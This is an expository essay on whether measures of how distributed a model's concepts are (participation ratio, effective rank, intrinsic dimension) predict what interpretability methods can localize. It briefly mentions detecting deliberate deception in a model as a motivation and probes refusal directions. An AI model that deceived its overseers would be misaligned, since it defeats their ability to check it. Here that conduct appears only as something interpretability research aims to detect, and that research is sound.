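# Measuring how distributed a model's concepts are, and whether this predicts what interpretability can find

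## What it means for a concept to be distributed, and why that might make it hard to find

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Interpretability researchers try to explain how that arithmetic produces a given behaviour, such as a language model continuing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", or refusing one request and answering another. Often, especially in mechanistic interpretability, they look for a small part of the network that accounts for the behaviour, so that they can inspect it, change it or switch it off.

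Searching for the small part of a network that represents a concept assumes that such a part exists, and it may not. A concept here is a property of the input or intended output that a person can name and label, such as sentiment or the day of the week. It can have a unit of the network to itself, or it can exist only as a pattern across thousands of units, in which case researchers call it distributed. Several formulas measure how distributed a concept is. If these measurements predict which behaviours interpretability methods can trace, researchers could use them to choose what to study before starting the slow work of tracing.

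### Activations, neurons and directions

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls a vector's path through the stack the residual stream. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the vector. At any depth, the vector is the original plus everything that earlier layers have added.

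Each layer is either an attention layer or a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP. Attention layers consist of several heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, and their hidden units are the neurons. A neuron takes in the token's vector and produces one number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. This is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat each neuron as a small addition in a fixed direction that can be switched on or off. The plural "activations" refers to all these intermediate numbers, both in the residual stream and in the neurons.

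The entries of the residual stream, called its coordinates, differ from neurons. Each neuron passes through a nonlinear function separately, which makes its axis special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis. Nothing similar singles out the coordinates of the stream. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. So it makes sense to ask what neuron 512 stands for, but much less sense to ask what coordinate 512 stands for.

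A real residual stream has hundreds to tens of thousands of coordinates, but three are enough for an example. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, begins with a space in which (1, 0, 0) means "cat" and (0, 1, 0) means "dog". A text that is mostly about cats and a little about dogs might give (3, 1, 0), and anyone could read both concepts straight off. Now tilt the code, so that "cat" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "dog" is (0.8, −0.6, 0). The same text gives three parts of the first plus one of the second:

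$$3\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) + 1\,(0.8,\,-0.6,\,0) = (2.6,\,1.8,\,0).$$

Neither coordinate alone shows how strong a concept is any more, but both strengths can still be recovered. Multiplying the result entry by entry with the "cat" vector and adding the products gives 2.6 × 0.6 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 3. The same calculation with the "dog" vector gives 1. Each concept has a direction, a line along which the activations move as the concept gets stronger, so "cat" still takes up one dimension even though it now involves two coordinates. The two lines together span a two-dimensional subspace, which leaves the third coordinate free for other uses.

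The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions. Its classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In the essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team accepts a weak version of the hypothesis, that networks encode some or many of their concepts as directions, but doubts the strong version, that they encode all or nearly all of them this way. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, would prefer practitioners not to build on the hypothesis at all.

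### One unit per concept, or many

The debate over local and distributed codes is older than transformers. In his lecture notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), Bau uses the term "local representation" for the view that individual neurons correspond to variables a person could interpret. He contrasts it with the view of Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, who argued in the 1980s that all the neurons store information together, in a way that cannot be reduced to what single units do.

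*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates the difference with coloured shapes, an example adapted from Thorpe's 1989 writing on neuroscience. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, so sixteen possible objects.

Sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes, can be encoded in several ways. A purely local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object. It is wasteful but very flexible, because it can represent any set of objects at once and a later neuron can respond to any chosen group of them. A compositional code uses eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, so a red square activates two of them. A dense code uses only four neurons, since four on-off neurons have sixteen possible states. In the dense code, no single neuron has a meaning on its own, and a later neuron that only adds up its inputs cannot in general pick out "red".

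Olah thinks it is a mistake to place these codes on a single scale from local to distributed, which matters for anyone who wants to measure how distributed a concept is. The compositional code spreads an *object* over several neurons, but each *concept* (red, square) has its own neuron. This makes interpretability easier because there are eight things to learn instead of sixteen, and the saving grows quickly with more properties. The dense code makes interpretability harder because it packs many items into overlapping patterns. The two strategies also compete. By Olah's count, $m$ neurons can hold about $m$ concepts that combine freely, or on the order of $\exp(m)$ items that never combine. He considers another kind of spreading, the tilt in the cat-and-dog example, trivial because rotating a code does not change its geometry, but it does matter to someone who measures distribution by counting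 neurons.

Composition has a drawback of its own, which Hinton and his colleagues had already noticed. When a red circle and a blue square appear together, the same four neurons in the eight-neuron code respond as for a blue circle and a red square, so the code doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a plane can hold three concepts along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two readings of −0.5 are interference, and a ReLU (a common function in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes them. If the first two concepts are both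 present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of those two appears half as strong as it is. Superposition therefore works well only when concepts rarely occur together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. Their toy network squeezes $n$ made-up features into $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

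When most features were active most of the time, the network represented the $m$ most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features active less often, the network represented additional ones, at first as pairs pointing in opposite directions. Without the ReLU, no superposition appeared. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of it would carry over to real networks. Real networks do have room for it, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space, as Guha explains.

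A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image model, responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls how examples like it persuaded the field that networks are tangled. Superposition would explain such neurons, since with more concepts than neurons, some neurons have to represent more than one. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. If the two coordinates in the tilted cat-and-dog code were neurons, both would respond to cats and to dogs, though the code has no superposition. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

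Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks transformers use compressed representations in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. This is at least plausible, because one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Halfway up a fifty-layer model, the neurons below outnumber the coordinates by a hundred to one, and they all communicate through the same stream.

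### How researchers look for a concept

Two of the standard methods only read activations. In probing, a researcher collects activations from texts with and without the concept and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but doesn't show that the model uses it. Olah points out that a probe on the sixteen-neuron local code would easily find "red" by adding up the red objects' neurons, although that code has no unit or feature for red. The other method, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), needs no labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning even where the neurons do not.

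Other methods intervene in the model to see what changes. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change the output. For example, researchers at Anthropic amplified a Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of their models. Ablation switches units off, often by setting them to zero. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) kept only the most active neurons on each token, zeroed the others and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

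Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then copies the activation of one component from the first run into the second. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Circuit discovery repeats such interventions on many components and connections and discards the ones that have little effect on the behaviour. The remaining subset, called a circuit, should reproduce the behaviour with the rest of the model switched off.

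### What counts as finding it

Localizing a behaviour means finding a small part of the network that passes three tests. The part is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when researchers switch off everything else, *necessary* if the behaviour disappears when they switch off only that part, and *specific* if switching it off leaves other behaviours intact.

A component can easily pass one test and fail another. A model's first layer is necessary for almost everything the model does, because every word passes through it, so it isn't specific to any one behaviour. An attention head may be sufficient without being necessary if a second head does the same job and still works when the first is removed. A component whose removal ruins the behaviour may perform only one step of it.

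Testing specificity also requires a control. In 2009 neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain with MRI. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. A researcher who has localized a behaviour should therefore check that the same procedure gives a clearly worse result on an untrained network, or on an equally large random part of the trained one.

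A behaviour's tractability is how far a given method can localize it with a given amount of effort. The same behaviour can be hopeless for one method and easy for another.

### The argument that spread predicts difficulty

Distributed concepts are probably harder to find, partly because there are more combinations to search. Among 10,000 neurons, there are 10,000 candidates for a single responsible neuron, but about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. The tests for sufficiency, necessity and specificity also become harder to pass. If a behaviour draws a little on every part of the network, no small part is sufficient to produce it. If the network holds several copies of a concept, no single copy is necessary. If concepts overlap, removing one also damages its neighbours, so the effect is not specific to that concept.

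Safety researchers have another reason to care whether concepts are distributed. Bau explains that Elhage, Hume and colleagues wanted to list every feature of a model to be confident that it would never, for example, deliberately deceive. If each neuron represented one concept, listing the neurons would be enough.

Some critics conclude that mechanistic interpretability will fail. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares AI models to the weather and to living things, complex systems with countless weak connections that nobody studies molecule by molecule. It suggests that SAEs have struggled "possibly" because concepts are "distributed too widely across the network". It favours a top-down approach, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and manipulate those patterns. This allows that a concept researchers can't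 find by searching through neurons may still be quite accessible as a direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws a milder conclusion, that researchers need more abstract or distributed ways of dividing up a network because neurons and heads match functional roles poorly.

The essay on the strong feature hypothesis argues that a chess program may "know" how a knight moves without any internal component that represents the rule, because the knowledge lies in the combined behavior of many small circuits. If deception or a goal were tacit in this way, there might be no direction to find, and therefore nothing whose spread could be measured.

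Several researchers, however, deny that concepts are tangled together, or that it matters if they are. Cammarata holds that most neurons are interpretable as they stand, as do Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This claim set off a dispute in late 2026. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead consider facts both distributed and readable.

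A worry about spread is not yet a forecast. To get from one to the other, one has to accept four premises:

1. Distributedness is one well-defined quantity.
2. Researchers can measure it reliably before they do the interpretability work.
3. It is stable enough across model sizes and across training for a forecast to carry over from one model to another.
4. The difficulty of localizing a behaviour rises with it.

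Most of the public argument concerns the fourth premise, which Shone and Dunlap's position on facts directly challenges. But even if the fourth premise is true, the forecast can fail because of a problem with the second. To measure how many dimensions "sentiment" occupies, someone has to find sentiment first, with labelled examples or a trained dictionary, and that is already a good part of the interpretability work. Measuring a whole layer avoids this circularity but doesn't describe any particular concept.

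Measurements also depend on the texts that produced the activations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether findings about neurons would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts, or patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. The same question applies to any measure of spread. The third premise matters most in practice, because a forecast is most useful for a large new model that nobody has studied, and the evidence for it will usually come from smaller and older models.

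The first premise is the weakest, because "How distributed is this concept?" can mean how many neurons respond to it or write it, how many dimensions it takes up, or how many components the behaviour causally depends on. A few invented cases show that these numbers can differ. The components in these cases are whole attention heads and whole MLP layers.

| Invented case | Neurons | Dimensions | Causally active components |
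|---|---|---|---|
| 500 neurons in one layer each add a little along the same direction | 500 | 1 | 1 |
| One attention head writes the day of the week as a point on a circle | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Two heads in different layers add the same direction | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 500 neurons rise and fall together with a concept that no later layer uses | 500 | 1 | 0 |

The first and last cases have the same neuron count, though only the first concept affects the output. The causal column also depends on the experiment. If either of the two heads in the third case is enough by itself, a researcher who ablates them one at a time will see no effect and count zero, while one who ablates both together will count two. Participation ratio and effective rank, two soft counts that researchers compute from how activations vary together, belong only in the dimensions column.

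## Participation ratio, effective rank and other counts taken from the covariance spectrum

Researchers compute both participation ratio and effective rank from a covariance matrix, a table of how activations vary together. To build one, a researcher picks a layer and a token position, runs the model on $N$ texts and records one activation vector for each. Subtracting the average vector leaves a vector $x_n$ with $d$ entries for text $n$, and the covariance matrix is

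$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n x_n^{T}.$$

Each diagonal entry is the variance of one neuron or coordinate. An off-diagonal entry is positive if two of them tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if they are uncorrelated. Two invented neurons might give

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Plotted against each other, the two neurons' activations form an oval cloud stretched along the diagonal. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the axes of that cloud, and the eigenvalues are the variances along those axes. The variance is 8 along the long axis, where both neurons rise together, and 2 along the short one. The variances of the neurons (5 + 5) and of the axes (8 + 2) both add up to 10. The covariance spectrum is the list of eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest.

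### Turning a spectrum into one number

The crudest count is the rank, which is the number of eigenvalues above zero. Real activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so with enough texts the rank usually comes out near the full width of the layer. Participation ratio discounts the slight variation:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

For the eigenvalues 8 and 2, the participation ratio is 100/68, or about 1.47. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is $D$. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio.

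Effective rank starts from each eigenvalue's share of the total variance, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Effective rank also equals $D$ for $D$ equal eigenvalues. But Roy and Vetterli, who introduced it in 2007, used the singular values of a matrix. For a centred data matrix with one row per text, these are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues, so they give weak directions more weight than the eigenvalues would. RankMe, which Garrido and colleagues proposed in 2023 for judging self-supervised image models without labels, applies the singular-value version to a model's embeddings and adds a tiny constant for numerical stability. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) uses eigenvalues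 instead, and divides both effective rank and participation ratio by the largest value possible, so the results are fractions. Two papers can therefore correctly report different effective ranks for the same activations.

Stable rank is simpler. It divides the total variance by the variance along the single largest direction, $\sum_i \lambda_i / \lambda_1$.

The choice of formula matters because the participation ratio can be the same for point clouds with different shapes. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (Wang, Mai and colleagues) gives the spectra {7, 7, 1} and {9, 3, 3} as an example. The first describes a cloud that is wide in two directions and thinner in the third, while the second describes a cloud stretched mainly in one direction. Both spectra sum to 15 and their squares both sum to 99, so both have a participation ratio of 225/99 = 25/11.

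| Count | {7, 7, 1} | {9, 3, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 3 | 3 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 2.44 | 2.59 |
| Participation ratio | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Stable rank | 2.14 | 1.67 |

By effective rank the cigar has more dimensions, by stable rank the pancake does, and by participation ratio they tie. The reason is that rank, eigenvalue-based effective rank, participation ratio and stable rank all belong to one family,

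$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)},$$

with $q$ equal to 0, 1, 2 and infinity respectively (for 1 and infinity, as limits). The larger $q$ is, the more the biggest eigenvalues dominate the result. So there is no fact about which of the two clouds is more spread out until someone has chosen a $q$, which is already a problem for the premise that distributedness is one well-defined quantity.

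These counts differ much more in large layers. Spectra often fall roughly as a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and $\alpha = 1$ would have an effective rank of about 430, a participation ratio of 48 and a stable rank of 9. At $\alpha = 2$ the participation ratio would be only 2.5. Some researchers report the decay exponent $\alpha$ instead of a count, estimating it from the slope of the eigenvalues plotted against their rank on logarithmic axes. The exponent captures more of the spectrum's shape than a single count does, but only if the spectrum follows a power law, and the estimate depends on which part of the curve is fitted.

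Researchers also count how many of the largest directions are needed to reach a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%. Chun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that links this count to participation ratio. By this rule, if the ratio is 20, the 20 largest directions typically hold 70–80% of the variance. But in the example with $\alpha = 1$, the 48 largest would hold only about half.

None of the counts depends on the overall size of the activations. Multiplying every activation by ten multiplies every eigenvalue by a hundred, but each eigenvalue's share of the total stays the same. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 language models for metaphors about twelve topics and converted the answers into vectors with a separate embedding model. "Time" was the least diverse topic by total variance within each model's answers,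 because four answers in five compared time to a river. Yet counting from the least diverse, it ranked 11th by effective rank and 12th by participation ratio, because the small variation among its answers was spread over many directions. These vectors were embeddings of finished text, not a model's internal activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Rotation changes every neuron and none of the counts

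Suppose one neuron carries a concept with variance 8, and a second neuron carries an uncorrelated concept with variance 2. The covariance matrix then has 8 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts and gives the matrix of fives and threes above. Both matrices have eigenvalues 8 and 2, so both have a participation ratio of 1.47.

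Rotating a layer's activations does not change any of these counts. Replacing every activation $x$ by $Rx$, where $R$ is any rotation, turns the covariance matrix $C$ into $RCR^{T}$, which has the same eigenvalues, and every formula above uses only the eigenvalues. A layer with one concept per neuron can therefore have the same spectrum as a layer in which each concept is spread over thousands of neurons. So these counts, whether low or high, are not evidence about whether individual neurons are interpretable.

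These counts use only the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and leave out the information in its eigenvectors. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with recordings from zebrafish brains, where the spectrum of a random sample of neurons closely resembled that of the whole population. When they replaced the eigenvectors with random ones, the resemblance disappeared, although keeping the eigenvalues left every count for the whole population unchanged.

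### Small samples make everything look low-dimensional

With $N$ texts, a centred covariance matrix has at most $N - 1$ eigenvalues above zero, so no count can exceed that. The bias sets in well before the ceiling. Leaving centring aside, one can rewrite participation ratio as a comparison between texts:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\langle x \cdot x\rangle^2}{\langle (x \cdot y)^2\rangle},$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the activations for two independently chosen texts and the angle brackets stand for averages. In a finite sample, the usual calculation also pairs each text with itself. A vector overlaps with itself far more than with a typical other vector, so these pairs inflate the denominator and lower the ratio. If all the vectors have about the same length, the result is roughly

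$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}}}.$$

A layer with a true participation ratio of 50 would be estimated at about 25 from 50 texts and about 45 from 500. With 100 texts, layers with true values of 100 and 1,000 would be estimated at about 50 and 91, so a tenfold difference would look less than twofold.

Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator leaves out terms that pair a text with itself. Subtracting the average introduces products of up to four texts, so the estimator averages over sets of distinct texts and needs at least four texts. It can correct for the sampling of neurons in the same way. This matters in a brain, where an experimenter records only a few neurons, but hardly matters in an artificial network, where every neuron is visible. A small bias remains because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

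The corrected estimator was tested on synthetic data with added noise and a known dimension of 50, and it recovered the right value across a wide range of sample sizes. It was then applied to Llama 3's activations at the last token of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only 48 of these sentences per language, the ordinary formula gave values that were much too low at every layer. It still showed the values rising towards the middle layers and then falling, but the corrected version also showed finer differences between layers. An uncorrected count may therefore be good enough for comparing layers on the same sample, but not for a statement such as "this layer has 30 dimensions".

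Even the ranking of models by participation ratio can be unreliable if the sample is small enough. Chakraborty and colleagues compared eight open models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. The models' ranking on ten prompts was almost unrelated to their ranking on 1,000 (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). With 100 prompts, the correlation was at least 0.98. But the values still changed between 100 and 1,000 prompts. For the largest model, the normalized ratio fell from 0.007 to 0.004.

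A shuffled control is another way to handle the problem. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shuffles each coordinate's values across the texts separately. This keeps the sample size and every coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates, so sample size alone can't explain a participation ratio far below the shuffled value. Reblitz-Richardson had earlier used a fixed cutoff of 30 but dropped it, partly because the ratio can't exceed 63 with 64 texts.

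### A few coordinates can hold most of the variance

Transformers often have a few residual-stream coordinates with very large values, which researchers call outlier dimensions or massive activations. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single coordinate held 32% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B and 59% in Qwen2.5-7B. In OLMo-3-7B, no coordinate held more than 1.4%.

If one such coordinate holds a share $s$ of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed $1/s^2$, however many other directions the model uses. The limit is just under 10 for a share of 32% and just under 3 for 59%. Effective rank is much less sensitive to a single large coordinate. If the remaining 68% of the variance in Llama were spread evenly over its other 4,095 dimensions, the participation ratio would still be below 10, but the effective rank would be about 535.

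The measured participation ratios were lower still, at 1.5 for Llama and 1.0 for Qwen, against 43 for OLMo. Shares of 32% and 59% can't by themselves make the ratios that low. If the figures come from the same activations, several outlier coordinates must vary together and form a single dominant direction.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) found a similar collapse by counting the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance. They recorded the residual stream only at nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words whose grammar they were studying.

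| Model | Width | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 402 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 835 | 1 | 452 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1,952 | 1 | 1,925 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 4,096 | 1,772 | 2,279 | 1,550 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,722 | 2,051 | 1,119 |

The collapse of Qwen2.5-1.5B's middle-layer variance into one direction coincides with activations of around 8,000, whereas Llama's reach only 30 to 40. Li and Subramani also trained linear probes to read a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, from the same activations. Halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe was 96% accurate across eight categories, compared with 97% in Llama. The layer therefore still represented grammatical information, in directions that together held less than a tenth of the variance.

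Chakraborty and colleagues report that outliers are only a moderate problem. Across their eight models, the largest coordinate held between 1% and 17% of the variance, with an average of 9%. When they clipped the five largest coordinates at three standard deviations and recomputed both counts, the order of the models did not change.

This is limited reassurance, because by default they measure the last layer. In the middle layers of the same eight models, they find nearly all the variance in one direction, as Li and Subramani do for some models. The clipping is also mild. A coordinate that is zero on 99 tokens and 8,000 on the hundredth has a standard deviation of about 800. Clipping would reduce this to about 250, still far more than for a coordinate that never goes above 40. So the result supports comparing these models at their last layers, but it doesn't justify trusting raw counts from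 the middle of a network, where much interpretability work takes place.

### The answer depends on the token and the scaling

Results for Llama also appear to conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues find almost one-dimensional middle layers in a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, but Li and Subramani need more than 2,000 components for Llama-3.1-8B. The most likely explanation is that Chakraborty and colleagues pool all tokens, while Li and Subramani use only selected words. Massive activations tend to occur at particular tokens, especially the first one in a text. Llama normally puts a special start token before the text, so none of the selected words comes first. GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 do not, so a sentence's opening word can be the first token, which may partly explain why those three collapse in the table.

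For each model, Reblitz-Richardson measured several token positions in each of 240 texts. One was the control token just before the model's answer, where the decision to refuse a request is readable, and the others were in the request itself. A separate measurement on request tokens shows the effect of standardization, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

| Model | Token before the answer | Last token of the request | Average over the request | Separate sample, raw | Separate sample, standardized |
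|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 62.8 | 40.4 | 43 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 42.4 | 32.7 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.3 | 97.3 | 26.7 | 1.5 | 89 |

Llama's participation ratio ranges from 1.5 to 97.3, depending on the position, the texts and the scaling. It is higher than OLMo's at the last token of the request and lower everywhere else.

The low values at the token before the answer arise because activations there vary in few directions, not because of outliers. In OLMo, the largest coordinate at that token holds only 0.2% of the variance, and standardizing raises the ratio only from 14.7 to 20.3. A low count can be a useful warning of this limited variation. Reblitz-Richardson asked whether the direction for refusal lies inside a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. In a space of about 15 effective dimensions, any direction overlaps with such a subspace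 by roughly $\sqrt{3/14.7} \approx 0.45$ by chance. Directions already known to be moral overlapped with it by 0.40 to 0.47, while the top 5% of random directions exceeded 0.557. A low overlap at that token would therefore not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality.

Standardization deals with outliers, but it also gives a coordinate that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot, and it makes the result depend on the choice of axes. The two neurons with the matrix of fives and threes have equal variances, so standardizing leaves their participation ratio at 1.47. If the cloud of points is first rotated so that its principal axes line up with the neurons, the variances become 8 and 2 with no correlation. Standardizing then makes both variances 1 and raises the ratio to 2. This dependence on axes may be acceptable for neurons, which have a privileged basis, but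 it is harder to justify for the coordinates of the residual stream.

Researchers can also remove the largest coordinates, but this can lead to a different conclusion than standardizing. In Qwen, the overlap between refusal and the moral subspace was 0.20 after standardizing, above the 0.10 for control directions. After removing every coordinate with more than 5% of the variance, the overlap was 0.21, well below the controls' 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson thinks that when the two corrections disagree, researchers should change the token position or the text format instead of choosing between them.

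### A layer's dimension is not a concept's dimension

All of these numbers depend on the texts as well as the model. A model that reads only weather reports will produce a narrower cloud than the same model reading an encyclopedia. Chakraborty and colleagues ran eight models on three collections, two of instructions with answers and one of Wikipedia articles. The same model's participation ratio differed by up to a factor of three between collections. The order of the models changed less, with rank correlations between collections of 0.67 to 0.86 for participation ratio and 0.88 to 1.00 for effective rank. But the order also depends on how one summarizes the results. The researchers measured each model on texts cut to several lengths and kept the highest value. Keeping the lowest value instead gave an order by effective rank that had a correlation of −0.31 with the original.

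Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that such measurements, which take little compute, could help researchers decide which models or layers deserve closer mechanistic study, but they did not test this. The measurements are also hard to use for studying a particular behaviour, because a layer's spectrum mixes everything that varies across the texts. A layer with a participation ratio of 80 may represent sentiment along a single line, and adding an unrelated concept can raise the ratio to 81 without changing how the layer represents sentiment.

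The counts also can't be used to tell how many concepts a layer holds. If the three concepts that share a plane at angles of 120 degrees vary independently and equally, the cloud of activations is round and the participation ratio is 2, the same as for two concepts at right angles. The counts can't detect superposition here because they can't exceed the number of dimensions.

Rare concepts barely affect these counts. A concept present at strength 1 in half of the texts has a variance of 0.25 along its direction. At the same strength in one text in a thousand, its variance is about 0.001, or 250 times smaller. Deliberate deception is presumably rare in ordinary text, and choosing texts in which it is common would again require labelled examples.

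High variance along a direction doesn't mean that the model uses that direction. Reblitz-Richardson ran OLMo-3 on 42 pairs of requests that differed in their moral content and copied activations from one member of each pair to the other. Copying only the component with the highest variance reproduced 3% of the full copy's effect on refusal and 5% of its effect on the model's moral judgment. Copying 16 components reproduced 24% and 66%.

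## Intrinsic dimension and curved representations

All the counts computed from the covariance spectrum measure linear dimensions, but activations can lie on a curve. Suppose a layer represents an angle $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. If the angles are uniformly distributed, each coordinate has a variance of 1/2 and the two are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is exactly 2, even though the angle alone is enough to locate any point.

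Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, separate these two counts. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of continuous variables that can locate every point on a surface. The embedding dimension is the number of flat dimensions that the surface extends into. A flat ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and an embedding dimension of 2. Bending the ring out of its plane, like a twisted rubber band, raises the embedding dimension to 3 or more but leaves the intrinsic dimension at 1. (Fine-tuning research uses the name "intrinsic dimension" for a different quantity, the number of parameters that a model has to adjust to learn a task.)

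The two counts can differ greatly. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) considers a ring of neurons that together represent an angle. Each neuron's response follows a bell curve centered on its preferred angle. As the angle changes, different neurons become active, so the path traced by their activity keeps turning into new dimensions. The number of principal components needed to capture a fixed share of the variance is inversely proportional to the width of the bell curves.

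Their formula for the spectrum also gives the participation ratio. If the standard deviation of each bell curve is 10% of the circle's circumference, the ratio is 3.3. At 1% it is about 39, though the intrinsic dimension is still 1. The gap between the participation ratio and the intrinsic dimension is much wider with more variables, because the neurons have to cover every combination of values. At the 10% width, the participation ratio is about 16 for two circular variables and about 260 for four. De and Chaudhuri prove that the ratio grows at least exponentially with the number of variables, so more data would not help a linear method find the four variables.

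### Estimating the dimension from neighbouring points

A researcher sees only a finite set of points, not the surface they lie on. The most common estimator, TwoNN, comes from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. For each point, it uses only the distance $r_1$ to the nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to the second nearest. The derivation takes four steps:

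1. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the volume within a small distance $r$ of a point is proportional to $r^d$.
2. If the points fall independently and with roughly constant density, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere closer than the second one.
3. The chance that it lies within $r_2/m$ is therefore $(1/m)^d$. This is the same event as the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ being larger than $m$, so $P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}$.
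4. Taking logarithms gives $-\ln P(\mu > m) = d \ln m$, a straight line through the origin with slope $d$.

On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. On a plane, a quarter of them do, and in ten dimensions, one in 1,024. These fractions don't depend on the density of the points, so the density can vary across the surface as long as it is nearly constant between each point and its second-nearest neighbour.

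Five invented points show the calculation.

| $r_2/r_1$ | $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ | Share of points with a larger ratio | $-\ln(\text{share})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 1.3 | 0.262 | 0.6 | 0.511 |
| 1.6 | 0.470 | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| 2.2 | 0.788 | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| 3.5 | 1.253 | 0 | infinite |

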